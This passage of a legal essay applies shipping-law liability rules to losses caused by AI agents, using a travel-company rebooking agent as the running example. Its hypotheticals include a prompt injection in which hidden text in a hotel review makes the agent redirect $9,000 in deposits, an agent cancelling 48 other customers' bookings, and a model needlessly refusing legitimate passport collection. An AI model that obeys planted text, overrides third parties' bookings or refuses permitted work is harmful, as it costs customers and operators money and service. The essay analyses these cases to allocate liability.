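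Operators could reduce their liability under this division by giving vague orders. An operator who types "find somewhere cheap" instead of naming a hotel website leaves the choice of site to the agent, so the seller would be liable if the agent visited a fraudulent one. Noam Kolt's warning about companies that reduce their liability by controlling less applies to operators too. The seller can reduce the problem by limiting the agent to approved sites unless an operator names another.

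### An order with no safe way to carry it out

An airline cancels a flight, and an operator tells the travel company's agent to get all 60 stranded passengers onto the next flight that evening, with no exceptions. That flight has 12 free seats. Another 48 seats belong to the company's other customers, and the agent has permission to change their bookings. It cancels all 48 bookings.

The agent could not have carried out this order without harming somebody. The order was an effective cause of the loss, and a seller paid to rebook passengers has not agreed to bear the cost of impossible instructions. On the logic of the indemnity, the travel company should compensate the 48 customers and have no claim against the seller.

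The result changes if the operator asked only for the 60 passengers to get home as soon as possible. The agent could have used free seats the next morning, so cancelling the other bookings was its own choice and the seller should bear the loss. Alice's agent, in the accident that IMDA's group imagined, is similar. It could have waited or woken her, so her order did not require it to hack the cloud company.

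Even under the first order, the agent could have avoided harm by stopping and reporting that only 12 seats were free. A master given such an order would probably have a duty to refuse. The travel company can reply that the seller's agent should also have refused, and that its failure to do so was the real cause. This reply is strong if the agent could see whose seats it was cancelling, but weak if the booking system showed only a list of seats it was allowed to change.

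### Hostile text in a place the agent was sent

Suppose an operator tells the agent to reserve rooms through a particular hotel listing site. Someone has posted a review there with hidden instructions for AI agents to send deposits to a different account. The agent follows them, and the travel company loses $9,000. Assume the seller had prepared the agent properly, with a sensible limit on payments, so unfitness did not cause the loss.

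If the contract contained a promise like the one in *The Eastern City*, the answer would depend on the attack and the site's history.

| What happened | At sea | Who would bear the $9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A competent agent would have ignored the text | A danger that good seamanship avoids | Seller |
| The text would have fooled a competent agent, and such posts were common on the site | A normal danger of the port | Travel company |
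| The text would have fooled a competent agent, and the site had no history of such posts | An abnormal occurrence | Seller, or its insurer |

Lord Clarke's answer about San Francisco also applies if the seller argues that every order to visit a website is an order into danger because hidden text can appear on any page. A danger that could theoretically arise anywhere is not a characteristic of one place. The relevant facts are how often hidden text has appeared on that site and how likely it was when the operator gave the order. Sailors have had centuries to settle what good seamanship requires, but the attacks on AI agents and the defences against them keep changing, so a court would need evidence of how comparable agents handled similar text at the time.

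The travel company would have a better case if it had made no promise about safe places. Hostile text is a known hazard of browsing the web, so a seller that charges for a web-browsing agent has probably accepted that risk, much as a shipowner accepts ordinary bad weather.

For public websites, this second result is also more sensible. The seller can see attacks on all its customers and correct the agent for everyone, while one travel company may know little about a site beyond its prices. A strict promise of safety is reasonable for places the travel company controls, such as its own document store or a supplier's private portal, because it decides who can write there. For public sites that an operator picks, the parties could copy the tanker charters and require only reasonable care, which would mean avoiding sites with a known problem. They would need to write this standard into the contract.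 If a court read a software contract as the US Supreme Court read the *Athos I* clause, a customer that simply promised to use the agent on "safe" sites would have guaranteed that those sites were safe.

### Refusing an order

A model that declines an instruction because it appears dangerous is doing roughly what a ship's master may do when given a dangerous order. Under the shipping rule, the owner is liable both when the master refuses an order needlessly and when the master obeys one carelessly, so an owner cannot avoid liability just by employing a timid or compliant master.

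Suppose the operator asks the agent to collect 60 passengers' passport numbers, which the airline requires, and the model refuses because the request resembles identity theft. By the time a person collects them, the cheap seats have gone. Like the *Hill Harmony* master's decision, the refusal responds to a danger met elsewhere, not to anything in the present task. Evidence that other agents routinely collect passport numbers for airlines would serve the same purpose as the evidence about the 360 ships. The seller should bear the extra cost and could recover it from the model provider if the model's training caused the refusal. If the seller had instructed the agent never to handle identity documents, it would have no such claim.

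In deciding whether a refusal was justified, the Court of Appeal emphasised the master's good faith, which has no obvious equivalent in an AI model. The arbitrators instead asked whether he had a good reason to refuse, an approach that the House of Lords upheld and that transfers more easily to software. A court could ask whether a competent agent with the same information would have refused. Unlike with a master, it could also repeat the same instruction to the model many times and see how often it refuses.

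Losses are harder to allocate when an agent carelessly obeys an improper order. A master need not hand over cargo to someone who cannot produce the bill of lading, even if the charterer orders him to. Likewise, an agent should refuse if its operator tells it to refund a ticket to a caller with no proof of purchase. If it pays, and the real passenger then claims the money, both the operator's order and the agent's failure to refuse have contributed to the loss. The charterer's indemnity would not normally cover a loss caused by the owner's negligence, so the agent's seller, who is in the owner's position, might bear the whole loss of, say, $800. If the operator knew that the caller had no proof, it would be fairer to divide the loss between the two companies.

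The loss from a needless refusal falls mostly on companies that have a contract with each other and can agree a price for it, while careless obedience can harm a hotel or a passenger who agreed to nothing. This is a reason to let a model refuse in doubtful cases without its provider having to pay, and to keep compensation for needless refusals modest. The *Hill Harmony*'s charterers claimed only the extra hire and fuel, and a similar limit for AI would restrict compensation to the fee and the added cost of finishing the task another way. If providers had to pay for every booking a refusal lost, they would have a reason to train models that seldom refuse.

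## Fixed shares of loss in contracts between businesses

The owners and charterers of the *Hill Harmony* waited more than six years for a final ruling on a claim of less than $90,000. Shipowners and time charterers settle many claims for damaged cargo far more cheaply, because their contracts fix in advance what percentage each pays.

The percentages come from the Inter-Club Agreement, drawn up in 1970 by the mutual insurance clubs that cover shipowners, and many charterers, against claims by others. A cargo owner usually collects from the shipowner, who then tries to recover some or all of the money from the charterer. The New York Produce Exchange form made the result hard to predict because it leaves navigation to the owner but has the charterer load and stow the cargo under the master's supervision, so both may have contributed to the same damage. According to *The Inter-Club New York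 produce exchange agreement*, a guide by West P&I, one of the clubs, the two sides often disputed their shares, and a legal decision was costly. Because a club often insured each company, a lawsuit mainly moved money from one insurer to another, minus legal fees.

The clubs recommend the agreement to their members, and it binds a shipowner and a charterer once their charter includes it. The 1993 and 2015 versions of the New York form include it, but companies that use the 1946 version have to add a clause.

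### Sharing a claim of $1,000,000

The current text is the International Group of P&I Associations' *Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 2011 (as amended July 2025)* (2025). (P&I stands for protection and indemnity.) It covers a claim only if the cargo owner made it under a contract of carriage that the charter authorised, on terms at least as favourable to the carrier as the Hague Rules. One of the two companies must already have settled and paid the claim, and must normally have notified the other within 24 months of delivery. West P&I explains that a poor settlement still qualifies unless the claim was too weak for any reasonable owner or club to negotiate over.

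Suppose a shipowner pays a cargo owner $1,000,000, including interest and legal costs, which the agreement also divides. Under clause 8, each party's share depends on what caused the claim.

| What the claim arose from | Shipowner bears | Charterer bears | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseaworthy ship, or an error or fault in navigation or management | $1,000,000 | $0 | That the claim "in fact" arose this way |
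| An unseaworthy ship, where cargo handling caused the unseaworthiness | $0 | $1,000,000 | Shipowner must prove the link |
| Loading, stowage, lashing, discharge, storage or other handling | $0 | $1,000,000 | That the claim "in fact" arose this way |
| The same, where the charter makes the master responsible for cargo handling | $500,000 | $500,000 | The wording of the charter |
| Bad cargo handling that an unseaworthy ship caused | $1,000,000 | $0 | Charterer must prove the link |
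| Short delivery, or cargo carried past its port | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing more |
| The same, where one company's theft, act or neglect was the cause | All or nothing | All or nothing | "Clear and irrefutable evidence" against that company |
| Any other cargo claim, including delay | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing more |
| The same, where one company's act or neglect was the cause | All or nothing | All or nothing | "Clear and irrefutable evidence" against that company |

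If seawater enters through a corroded hatch cover, the shipowner pays the whole claim. If badly lashed machinery breaks loose and makes a hole in the hull, the ship is unseaworthy, but the charterer pays once the shipowner proves that the lashing caused the hole. They each pay half of such a claim if the charter makes the master responsible for handling cargo. When the scales ashore show 200 tonnes less grain than the bill of lading, nobody may ever learn whether grain went missing or the measurements differ, so the shipowner and charterer split the claim.

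Clause 8 is harder on shipowners than the Hague Rules are. A shipowner bears 100% of a claim caused by an unfit ship even if it took reasonable care beforehand, so the dispute over reasonable care that took the *Muncaster Castle* to the House of Lords would not arise between owner and charterer. In the *Kamilla* case, water damaged a small part of the cargo, but the Algerian authorities rejected all of it and the owners had to pay for the whole cargo. *The Inter-Club Agreement after 50 years* (Russell, 2023) reports that the English court upheld the arbitrators' finding that the ship's unseaworthiness caused the loss.

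The clause also makes an equal split expensive to challenge. A company that wants to avoid one needs "clear and irrefutable evidence", a much higher bar than the usual civil standard of more likely than not. On a $20,000 claim, the company could save at most $10,000, and a single expert's report might cost that much.

When a charterer sublets the ship, the formula applies again between the charterer and the sub-charterer. Under clause 7, a company can share only the loss it has actually borne. If the shipowner pays $1,000,000 for an unexplained loss, it recovers $500,000 from the charterer, who recovers $250,000 from the sub-charterer. If the cargo owner had instead collected from the sub-charterer, the same steps in reverse would leave the sub-charterer bearing $500,000 and the shipowner $250,000. So in a chain of contracts with equal shares, the final division depends on which company the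 victim sues.

The clubs revised the agreement in 1984, 1996, 2011 and 2025. Steamship Mutual's *The Inter-Club New York Produce Exchange Agreement 1996* (2010) reproduces the 1996 text, which has the same percentages as today's. In 2011 the clubs gave a company that has put up security for a cargo claim the right to equivalent security from the other company. In 2025 they added that a company can share the cost of defending a claim with the other company even if the defence succeeds, a point on which arbitrators had disagreed.

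### Cause without blame

In December 2012 the *Yangtze Xing Hua* arrived off Iran with soya bean meal from South America. The charterers had not been paid for the cargo, so they ordered the ship to wait, and it waited for more than four months. Part of the meal overheated. The cargo interests claimed €5 million. The shipowners settled for €2,654,238 and sought the full amount from the charterers.

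The arbitrators rejected every allegation against the crew, who had monitored the cargo's temperature properly. They attributed the damage to the moisture and oil in the meal combined with the long wait. They did not think the charterers were at fault either, although they sensed that the charterers had profited from using the ship as cheap floating storage. The claim fell into the "all other" class, which is split equally by default. About €1.3 million depended on whether the order to wait was an "act" that moved the whole loss to the charterers.

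In *Transgrain Shipping (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Yangtze Navigation (Hong Kong) Co Ltd* (2017), the Court of Appeal held the charterers liable for the whole claim. They had argued that "act or neglect" meant fault, because if any act would do, their original order to load the cargo would make them liable every time. Lord Justice Longmore replied that the act must have caused the damage and that courts do not look into "causes of causes". Lord Justice Hamblen, who later gave the *CMA CGM Libra* ruling, called causation the critical question under clause 8 and saw no stated standard for judging blame.

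Longmore also quoted a 1989 judgment in which Mr Justice Hobhouse, who later sat on the *Hill Harmony* appeal, wrote that the agreement "solves insurance problems" and that hardship and moral blame are irrelevant to it. The formula is easier to apply because a company need not prove that anyone was careless, but someone must still find the cause. The parties still needed arbitrators to decide whether the crew, the cargo or the wait had ruined the meal.

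Arbitrators in another case reported in 2017 limited what counts as an "act". Condensation had damaged a cargo of steel, and the shipowners blamed the charterers for loading cargo at different temperatures in different ports. The charter specifically provided for those ports and cargoes, so the arbitrators found that loading them was not an "act". Russell concludes from the two decisions that an act need not be blameworthy but must go beyond performing the contract.

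### Has the formula reduced disputes?

Russell, who works for the marine insurer Gard, reviewed the agreement fifty years after it was made. In his experience, clubs can settle a simple shortage claim with a few emails, and shipowners generally do not pursue charterers for losses caused by unseaworthiness. Larger claims take longer because companies have more reason to pay lawyers to look for a way around the percentages, and English arbitrators and judges have produced a substantial body of law as a result.

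He also doubts that the equal splits are always fair. Arbitrators have divided a loss equally when the cargo spoiled because of its own nature, although the charterer is normally the party with a connection to the cargo. They have also applied the formula to "paper" shortages, in which no cargo was physically missing. He answers that a company's gains in one case will probably offset its losses in another, so the agreement is fair across an insurer's whole portfolio even when it is unfair to a particular shipowner.

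The evidence that the agreement works is thin. Russell points to how few cases are reported compared with the vast number of cargo claims, but he acknowledges that nobody can see the unreported ones. Gard is also a party to the agreement and recommends it to its members. Still, each club could have left on three months' notice, and instead they have renewed it four times. Competing companies that pay the claims themselves would be unlikely to keep a formula that cost them more than litigation did.

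### Each side bears its own losses

Judges have compared the Inter-Club Agreement with the "knock-for-knock" agreements that motor insurers once used, under which each insurer paid for its own customer's car regardless of who caused the crash. The comparison is loose, because the division under clause 8 still depends on what caused the loss. Charters for vessels that serve offshore oil platforms commonly follow the knock-for-knock pattern more closely. The vessel's owner bears damage to its vessel and injury to its crew, and the oil company bears damage to its platform and injury to its own workers, even if the other side's negligence caused the loss.

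Suppose a supply boat's mate reverses into an oil platform, causing $1,000,000 of damage to the platform and $200,000 to the boat. Under a knock-for-knock clause, the oil company bears the $1,000,000 and the boat's owner bears the $200,000. A rule based on cause would make the boat's owner bear both. The usual argument for knock-for-knock is that a small boat company could not easily insure against wrecking a platform worth hundreds of times its own fleet, whereas the oil company insures the platform anyway. Each side needs one policy, and neither has to investigate the mate. The drawback is that the boat's owner has less reason to train him. The clause also does nothing for people outside the contract, such as a fishing village harmed by an oil spill, since they have not agreed to it.

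If each side bore its own losses when an AI agent failed, the deployer would bear nearly all of them. The arrangement works offshore because both companies bring valuable property and people to the same place. A rebooking agent can destroy the travel company's records and spend its money, but the model provider has almost nothing at risk in the travel company's systems.

Knock-for-knock would suit two deployers better. If the travel company's agent and an airline's agent both had permission to change shared bookings, each company could agree to repair its own records after a mistake, whichever agent made it. They would save the cost of working out which agent had misled the other.

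### What AI companies' contracts provide

Model providers' standard terms already fix shares of loss by naming a responsible party, without regard to cause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) make the user responsible for its agents' actions, including purchases, and for the content they share on its behalf. The user must also oversee the agents with instructions, limits and review suited to the task. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding whether a person should review the model's output before use. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) expressly make individual users responsible for every action the service takes for them. xAI holds a business that resells its service responsible for each end user.

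These clauses do not distinguish between a bad instruction and a fault in the model. The customer is in the same position whether an agent wipes a database because its user asked it to or because of a flaw in training.

A customer who thinks the provider should still pay must show that the provider broke a promise. Anthropic supplies its commercial services "as is", without any warranty that outputs are accurate or fit for a purpose. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promised only that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. A wrong flight date would rarely breach this promise, because documentation describes how to use a model and does not guarantee its answers.

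Both contracts also cap each party's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither party is generally liable for the other's lost profits. Anthropic's cap covers claims in negligence and strict product liability as well as in contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI's newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. It has the same 12-month limit, according to an automated summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. For trial versions of its products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the cap to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower.

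Suppose the travel company paid its provider $40,000 in the past year and a flaw in the model causes $1,000,000 of losses. The company can recover at most $40,000, or 4% of the losses, and only if it proves that the provider broke the contract or was negligent. If the model's choices count as navigation, a shipowner in the provider's place would bear 100% of the losses under clause 8, without proof of carelessness.

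The indemnities also leave the customer exposed. Both providers agree to cover claims that their services infringe intellectual property, with exceptions such as infringement that results from combining the output with other companies' products. Neither indemnity covers wrong bookings, deleted records or harm to strangers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required the customer to cover outsiders' claims related to the customer's own applications, and the cap did not apply to that duty. If a hotel sued OpenAI because the travel company's agent had flooded its website, the travel company would apparently have had to pay OpenAI's costs and damages, even if a fault in the model had caused the flood. This result is not certain, because some American courts read such clauses narrowly when they would protect a company from its own negligence. Anthropic's version is narrower and covers claims related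 to the customer's inputs or to prohibited uses, although a lawyer could argue that every task an agent performs is related to an input.

Capping the provider's liability is partly justified. A provider that charges a few cents for a task does not know whether its model is choosing a seat or moving a company's savings. The deployer does know, and it can limit what the agent may spend. The cap also protects the provider from ruin if one flaw hits thousands of deployers at once. But it also applies to faults that only the provider could have found. A provider that saved $5 million by skipping safety tests would owe each affected customer no more than one that had tested thoroughly, unless the customer could prove conduct bad enough to lift the cap.

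### A possible schedule for AI agents

The following schedule is a hypothetical example modelled on clause 8, and no company or insurer uses it. It assumes an agent built on a hosted model, with the model provider, the deployer and a separate operator all bound by the same terms.

| What the claim arose from | Starting share | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable fault in the model, a failure in hosting or an unannounced change to the model | Provider 100% | Deployer 100% if the provider proves that the deployer's own fine-tuning caused the fault, or that the deployer ignored a published warning about it |
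| The agent's set-up, meaning its standing instructions, tools, permissions and missing checks | Deployer 100% | Provider 100% if the deployer proves that it followed the provider's documentation and the documentation was wrong |
| An operator's order, data or approval | Operator 100% | Deployer 100% if the operator proves that the agent's report or display misled it |
| Hostile text or another attack from outside | Provider 50%, deployer 50% | One party 100% on clear evidence that its act or neglect let the attack succeed |
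| Any other wrong step, including an isolated error by the model | Provider 50%, deployer 50% | One party 100% on clear evidence that its act or neglect caused the loss |

Losses from isolated errors are the hardest to allocate because the time charter suggests that the provider should bear them, but the deployer also influences each step. Splitting these losses equally gives the provider a reason to make such errors rarer for all its customers and the deployer a reason to catch them in its own system.

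The schedule applies the rule from the *Yangtze Xing Hua* to orders. If the travel company's staff tell the agent to hold passengers' bookings for three days while the company waits for money, and the fares rise, the company bears the difference. It does so as long as the delay caused the loss, even if the order was reasonable and the staff had every right to give it.

Copying the phrase "clear and irrefutable evidence" would cause trouble, because a model's answers vary and a provider could refute almost any single test. A standard of clear evidence from logs or many repeated tests is more workable. One party holds much of that evidence, so a company that refuses to share relevant logs it holds should lose the right to rely on an exception. The notice period should be much shorter than 24 months, because few companies keep complete logs for that long.

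Fixed shares partly answer Noam Kolt's objection that companies may reduce their liability by controlling their agents less, because a deployer that stopped watching its agent would still bear half of every unexplained loss. But half shares weaken the incentive to take precautions. A check that costs $600 and would prevent an expected loss of $1,000 is worth buying, but a deployer that bears half the loss would save only $500 and may leave the check out. The exception for neglect corrects this only when somebody can prove the neglect.

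Providers would object to the amounts, since half of a $1,000,000 loss is $500,000, or 12.5 times the travel company's annual fee. Yet if one such customer in 1,000 suffered a loss of that size each year, the average cost would be $500 per customer, an extra 1.25% on a $40,000 bill. The calculation fails when one flaw hits many customers at once, so the schedule would need a cap. The standard contract that Carey describes for running autonomous ships from shore sets the limit at ten times the annual fee, which would be $400,000 here. The travel company would still have a worthwhile claim, compared with the $40,000 that the present terms allow.

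The percentages could not apply directly to a free open-weight model, because its provider often has no contract with the deployer. A company that hosts such a model for a fee could bear the provider's share of losses instead and set its fee to cover the risk.

### Repeat players, insurers and bargaining power

The clubs could agree on rough percentages because they dealt with each other so often. About a dozen club groups are parties to the 2025 text. Each handles many claims a year, sometimes for a shipowner and sometimes for a charterer, so a club that loses from an equal split in one claim may gain from an equal split in another. Claims staff also know the people on the other side and the local agents who negotiated with the cargo owner, which Russell thinks makes them readier to trust a settlement.

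A large AI provider sells repeatedly to thousands of deployers but rarely buys from them, so equal shares of loss would not average out between the two sides. Compared with the present terms, they would move money from providers to deployers every year, and providers would recover it through higher prices. This differs from the clubs' bargain, but it may still be a good one, since deployers would be buying a kind of insurance from the company best able to fix the model.

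Insurance on both sides is also less developed. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, note that existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI, while insurance written specifically for AI is still tiny. They expect it to grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. However, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to approve exclusions for claims tied to AI, including agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*, which cites the Financial Times. If such exclusions become common, many deployers would have to pay their share of a loss themselves, and a company facing a ruinous bill will fight harder over its share than an insurer with many other claims.

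The two predictions are compatible. Cyber insurance also grew partly because insurers took hacking out of general policies and sold cover for it separately. If the same few insurers came to cover both providers and deployers, they would have the same reason as the clubs to agree on a formula, because without one they would pay legal fees to move money among themselves.

The last condition is that neither side can impose its terms on the other. Shipowners and time charterers are usually both shipping businesses, and which one has more bargaining power depends on the freight market. Any change to the Inter-Club Agreement needs the written approval of every club. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its commercial terms for every customer by posting a new version 30 days ahead, and a small deployer can only accept it or leave. Large customers such as banks and airlines may be able to negotiate,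 so they are the most likely to get fixed shares first. A travel company with a $40,000 account would probably have to wait for its insurer or a trade association to bargain for it.

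## Defect or error when software makes the decisions

A schedule modelled on the Inter-Club Agreement would charge a model provider for a repeatable fault in its model and split the cost of an isolated error. On a $1,000,000 loss, the provider could owe $500,000 more for a repeatable fault than for an isolated error. Shipping lawyers have begun to argue about a similar distinction because some ships now steer themselves.

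The *Mayflower*, a crewless research ship, crossed the Atlantic from Plymouth, England, to Plymouth, Massachusetts, in June 2022. Its software checks the situation against the collision regulations, maps the risks and chooses a course without consulting a computer ashore. Few ships are that autonomous. Kei (2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS, observes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to ones that people supervise or support from a distance.

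The Hague Rules make a carrier liable if its lack of care left the ship unfit, but excuse the carrier for its crew's errors in navigation. Software that steers a ship is part of the ship's equipment and also does the crew's work, so its failures could fall under either rule.

### Two readings of a wrong turn

Sir Nigel Teare, the trial judge in the *CMA CGM Libra* case, said in a May 2023 speech that a ship is presumably unseaworthy if a defect in its software causes an accident (Association of Average Adjusters, *Annual Report 2023*). The owner is then liable only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. If the ship's artificial intelligence makes a mistake, he said, a court might well treat it as negligent navigation, like "an error by the officer of the watch", and the exception for negligent navigation would protect the carrier. He expected software engineers to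 become the important expert witnesses, which he found depressing.

Carey disagrees that the exception covers an AI's mistake, because it applies to the act, neglect or default of a master, mariner, pilot or servant of the carrier, and software is none of these unless the law makes it a legal person. The mistake is instead a system failure, which suggests unseaworthiness or a *latent defect*, a flaw that reasonable care would not reveal. The Hague Rules excuse carriers for latent defects, but Carey doubts that software flaws qualify. Another defence covers any other cause if the carrier proves that no fault of its own, its agents or its servants contributed. Courts rarely accept this defence, though Carey thinks it might cover a cyber-attack that careful protection could not have stopped.

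Other lawyers would rather change the law than choose between these categories. Writing about marine insurance, So and Sooksripaisarnkit argue that the doctrine of seaworthiness needs reformulating because it does not adequately cover AI or operation from shore.

Suppose a ship with nobody on board is carrying $5 million of machinery up a channel at night. Its AI mistakes the lights of an anchored barge for those of a buoy, turns too early and runs onto a sandbank, and seawater ruins the cargo. The carrier's liability to the cargo owners would depend on why this happened.

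| Cause of the early turn | On Teare's view | On Carey's view |
|---|---|---|
| A software fault that a careful carrier would have found | Carrier liable | Carrier liable |
| A software fault that a careful carrier would have missed | Carrier excused | Carrier probably excused if it proves that it took care |
| One misjudgement by an otherwise sound system | Carrier probably excused, as for negligent navigation | Navigation exception unavailable, so the carrier needs another defence |
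| A person steering from shore who was careless | Carrier excused | Carrier excused if that person counts as its master or servant |

Carey and Teare disagree mainly over a single misjudgement by the software. Carey has the better textual argument, since Article IV lists people. Teare's reading avoids the awkward result that a carrier would lose a defence by replacing tired officers with safer software. But the defence is already hard to justify for human crews, and its main rationale, that owners could not control a master at sea, is weaker for software that the carrier chose and could test ashore.

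Teare's distinction also runs into a technical problem. Investigators could replay the recorded camera and radar data through the same version of the software. If it turned too early every time, the mistake was already in the software when the ship left port, which sounds like a defect. An officer who confuses two lights tonight may get them right tomorrow, so a court can find him both competent and careless. That reasoning is harder to apply to software that always gives the same answer to the same data.

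The prudent-owner test can separate a defect from an error because it doesn't require a perfect navigation system. If the AI confuses a barge with a buoy once in 100,000 approaches, and good officers do so more often, a prudent owner who knew this would probably still have sailed. In that case the ship was fit, and the turn was an error in the sense Teare requires. If the AI confuses them once in 50 approaches, the ship was unfit.

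The line between defect and error also moves over time. The *Marjorie Seed* left the Clyde on Christmas Day 1924 and was lost on Troon Rock. The master had not plotted his course on the chart, and he ordered south-south-east when the pilot had advised south-south-west. In 1926 a court called this negligent navigation, so the cargo owners lost. Nobody argued that a ship without a passage plan was unfit, but under international guidelines a ship has needed one since 1999. Teare's *Seaworthiness, negligent navigation and safer ships* treats this wider duty as a way of encouraging safer shipping. Similarly, an agent's wrong date might count as an error until most companies check dates automatically, and after that as a sign that the agent was unfit.

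The parties will dispute whether a failure was a defect or an error, because the answer affects who pays. After the *Libra* ruling, shipowners' insurers told Teare that cargo claims now routinely alleged poor passage planning. A claims practitioner in his audience complained that cargo interests alleged unseaworthiness whatever the cause, even when the ship was at anchor or a refrigerator had started a fire.

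The Inter-Club Agreement largely avoids this argument between shipowner and charterer, because the owner bears 100% of a claim whether a defect or an error caused it. An AI contract could do the same by making one company liable for both defects and isolated errors. Carey suggests that cargo owners who object to the exception could have it removed by a clause in the bill of lading, which is simpler than amending a treaty.

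### The master ashore

People can steer or monitor a ship from a *remote operations centre*, an office linked to the ship by satellite, mobile network or fibre-optic cable. Carey cites a March 2026 report that one technician at the company Massterly was supervising three vessels at once. In Carey's view, the carrier's duty of care over the centre would cover competent staffing, backup systems and protection against hackers.

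The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force on 1 January 2032. In 2023, Teare understood that binding rules would arrive by 2028.

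Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, however it is operated. The master may work from a remote operations centre unless there are people on board. Masters may take over from one another during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but the master should check and approve the plan, and any change to it, before the ship follows it. The master must be able to override the navigation system immediately.

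These provisions affect the disagreement between Teare and Carey, although the code does not determine who compensates cargo owners. gCaptain reports that IMO's earlier review of its treaties had left open the master's legal role and liability for autonomous decisions. If a master ashore carelessly approves a dangerous plan before departure, the carrier would be liable under the *Libra* reasoning. During the voyage, the code may help the carrier, which can argue that the master neglected to override the AI. On Carey's own reading, a master's neglect falls within the exception.

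The carrier would then be better off proving that its master was inattentive than proving that he was alert but the AI turned too fast for him to react. Teare remarked that, to modern eyes, it seems curious for an employer to escape liability by proving its own employee's negligence. An AI agent's deployer should not be able to escape liability this way by naming an operator as responsible for each run. The IMO code at least calls for supervisors to have ample time and sufficient information to take over, which one person watching fifty agents would lack.

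### Suing the remote operations centre

A carrier may hire an outside firm to run the centre. That firm has no contract with the cargo owners, but Carey quotes a study by Barış Soyer, Andrew Tettenborn and George Leloudas of Swansea University suggesting it very possibly owes them a duty of care. If its staff negligently ran the ship onto a sandbank, the cargo owners could sue the firm even where the navigational fault exception protected the carrier.

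The Hague-Visby Rules extend the carrier's defences to its servants and agents but not to independent contractors, so the firm might have no defence of navigational fault and no limit on its liability. A Himalaya clause in the bill of lading could give the firm these protections if a court upheld it. If the firm's contract required the carrier to reimburse it for such claims, the carrier would pay for the error that the navigational fault exception was supposed to excuse.

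The contract between the carrier and the centre governs claims between them. In October, BIMCO (2024) announced AUTOSHIPMAN, a standard agreement for firms that manage remotely controlled or autonomous ships. BIMCO said these ships operate mainly on inland waterways and in coastal trades. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that the agreement holds the manager to a high standard of performance but does not hold the shipowner to the same standard.

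The manager's liability is much narrower than that standard suggests. The manager owes the shipowner nothing unless the owner proves that the loss resulted "solely" from negligence or wilful default by the manager or the people working for it. The cap of ten times the annual fee then applies to each incident, unless the manager caused the loss intentionally or by knowing recklessness. Another clause frees the manager from liability for the acts of the "crew", which is defined to include the operators ashore. The main exception is when the manager fails in its own duties, such as those concerning the crew and the centre.

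Carey reads the two clauses as separate regimes. The capped liability would apply when the manager gives an operator one of the manager's own contractual duties to perform, and the crew clause would apply when an operator makes a mistake while navigating. Suppose the annual fee in the example is $300,000. If the manager had put an untrained operator on the night shift and this alone caused the grounding, the carrier could recover up to $3 million for $5 million of ruined machinery. If a trained operator made a careless turn, the carrier might recover nothing. If a faulty sensor on the ship also contributed, the word "solely" could defeat the claim in either case.

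A firm that a deployer hires to watch its AI agents would be in a similar position, since the deployer's terms with its customers might not protect the firm. However, a stranded passenger has mostly lost money, whereas a cargo owner whose machinery is ruined has lost property. English courts in particular are much more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss when the claimant has no contract with the defendant.

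### Four sources of one mistake

Separating defect from error is harder for a language model than for a ship's navigation system. Suppose the travel company's rebooking agent reads "5/6" as 6 May when the passenger meant 5 June. Training may have made the model favour the American date format. The company's instructions may not have specified a format. The airline's booking system, which the agent uses as a tool, may have returned the date in a misleading form. Or the model may have misread this date by chance, though it nearly always gets such dates right.

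Chance plays a part because, at each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the right date has a probability of 99% and the wrong one 1%, about one booking in 100 will have the wrong date, even if nobody changes anything. The training, the instructions and the tool's output together set the 1%, and the random draw determines which passengers are affected.

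"Defect" and "chance" therefore describe the same mistake at different rates. Somebody has to choose a threshold between a competent sailor's occasional slip and a model that misreads every such date. A sensible threshold would be the error rate that a prudent deployer would tolerate for the task, which is lower for moving a passenger's savings than for suggesting a restaurant. It would also have to account for how well comparable models perform.

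### Replaying a run

Investigators can measure how often an agent makes a particular mistake by replaying the run. They restore the agent's full input from just before the mistake: the standing instructions, the passenger's messages, the earlier steps and the tools' output. They then run the same version of the model from that point many times and count how often it repeats the mistake. By changing one thing at a time, they can test what made the mistake more likely.

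The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| What the investigators ran | Wrong dates in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The original set-up | 40 |
| The same model, with the date format stated in the instructions | 4 |
| Another provider's model, with the original instructions | 6 |

With the original set-up, the agent picks the wrong date in 20% of runs, so the mistake this passenger suffered was not rare. Better instructions would have prevented 36 of the 40 mistakes (90%), and a different model would have prevented 34 (85%). Either company could therefore have prevented most of the mistakes on its own. The percentages cannot be the companies' shares of the blame, because they add up to 175%. How to divide the loss between two such companies is a legal choice that further reruns would not settle.

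A single rerun proves almost nothing, because the original set-up would give the right date four times out of five, and a provider could present that one result as evidence that its model was sound. Even 200 reruns can miss a rare fault, as can tests before launch, and the investigators might then wrongly conclude that the first mistake was a freak event.

A replay can also require data that nobody recorded. If the agent originally searched one airline's site but searches another in the rerun, there is no record of what the second site would have returned. The investigators have to simulate its reply, so the result depends partly on the quality of their simulation. Replays of a ship's voyage have the same limitation, because a ship that turns later than it originally did receives different radar images from then on. If the model is hosted, the provider may also have withdrawn the version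 that made the mistake. Even with the random draw switched off, small numerical differences between runs on shared computers can sometimes change the output.

### Experiments on finding the cause

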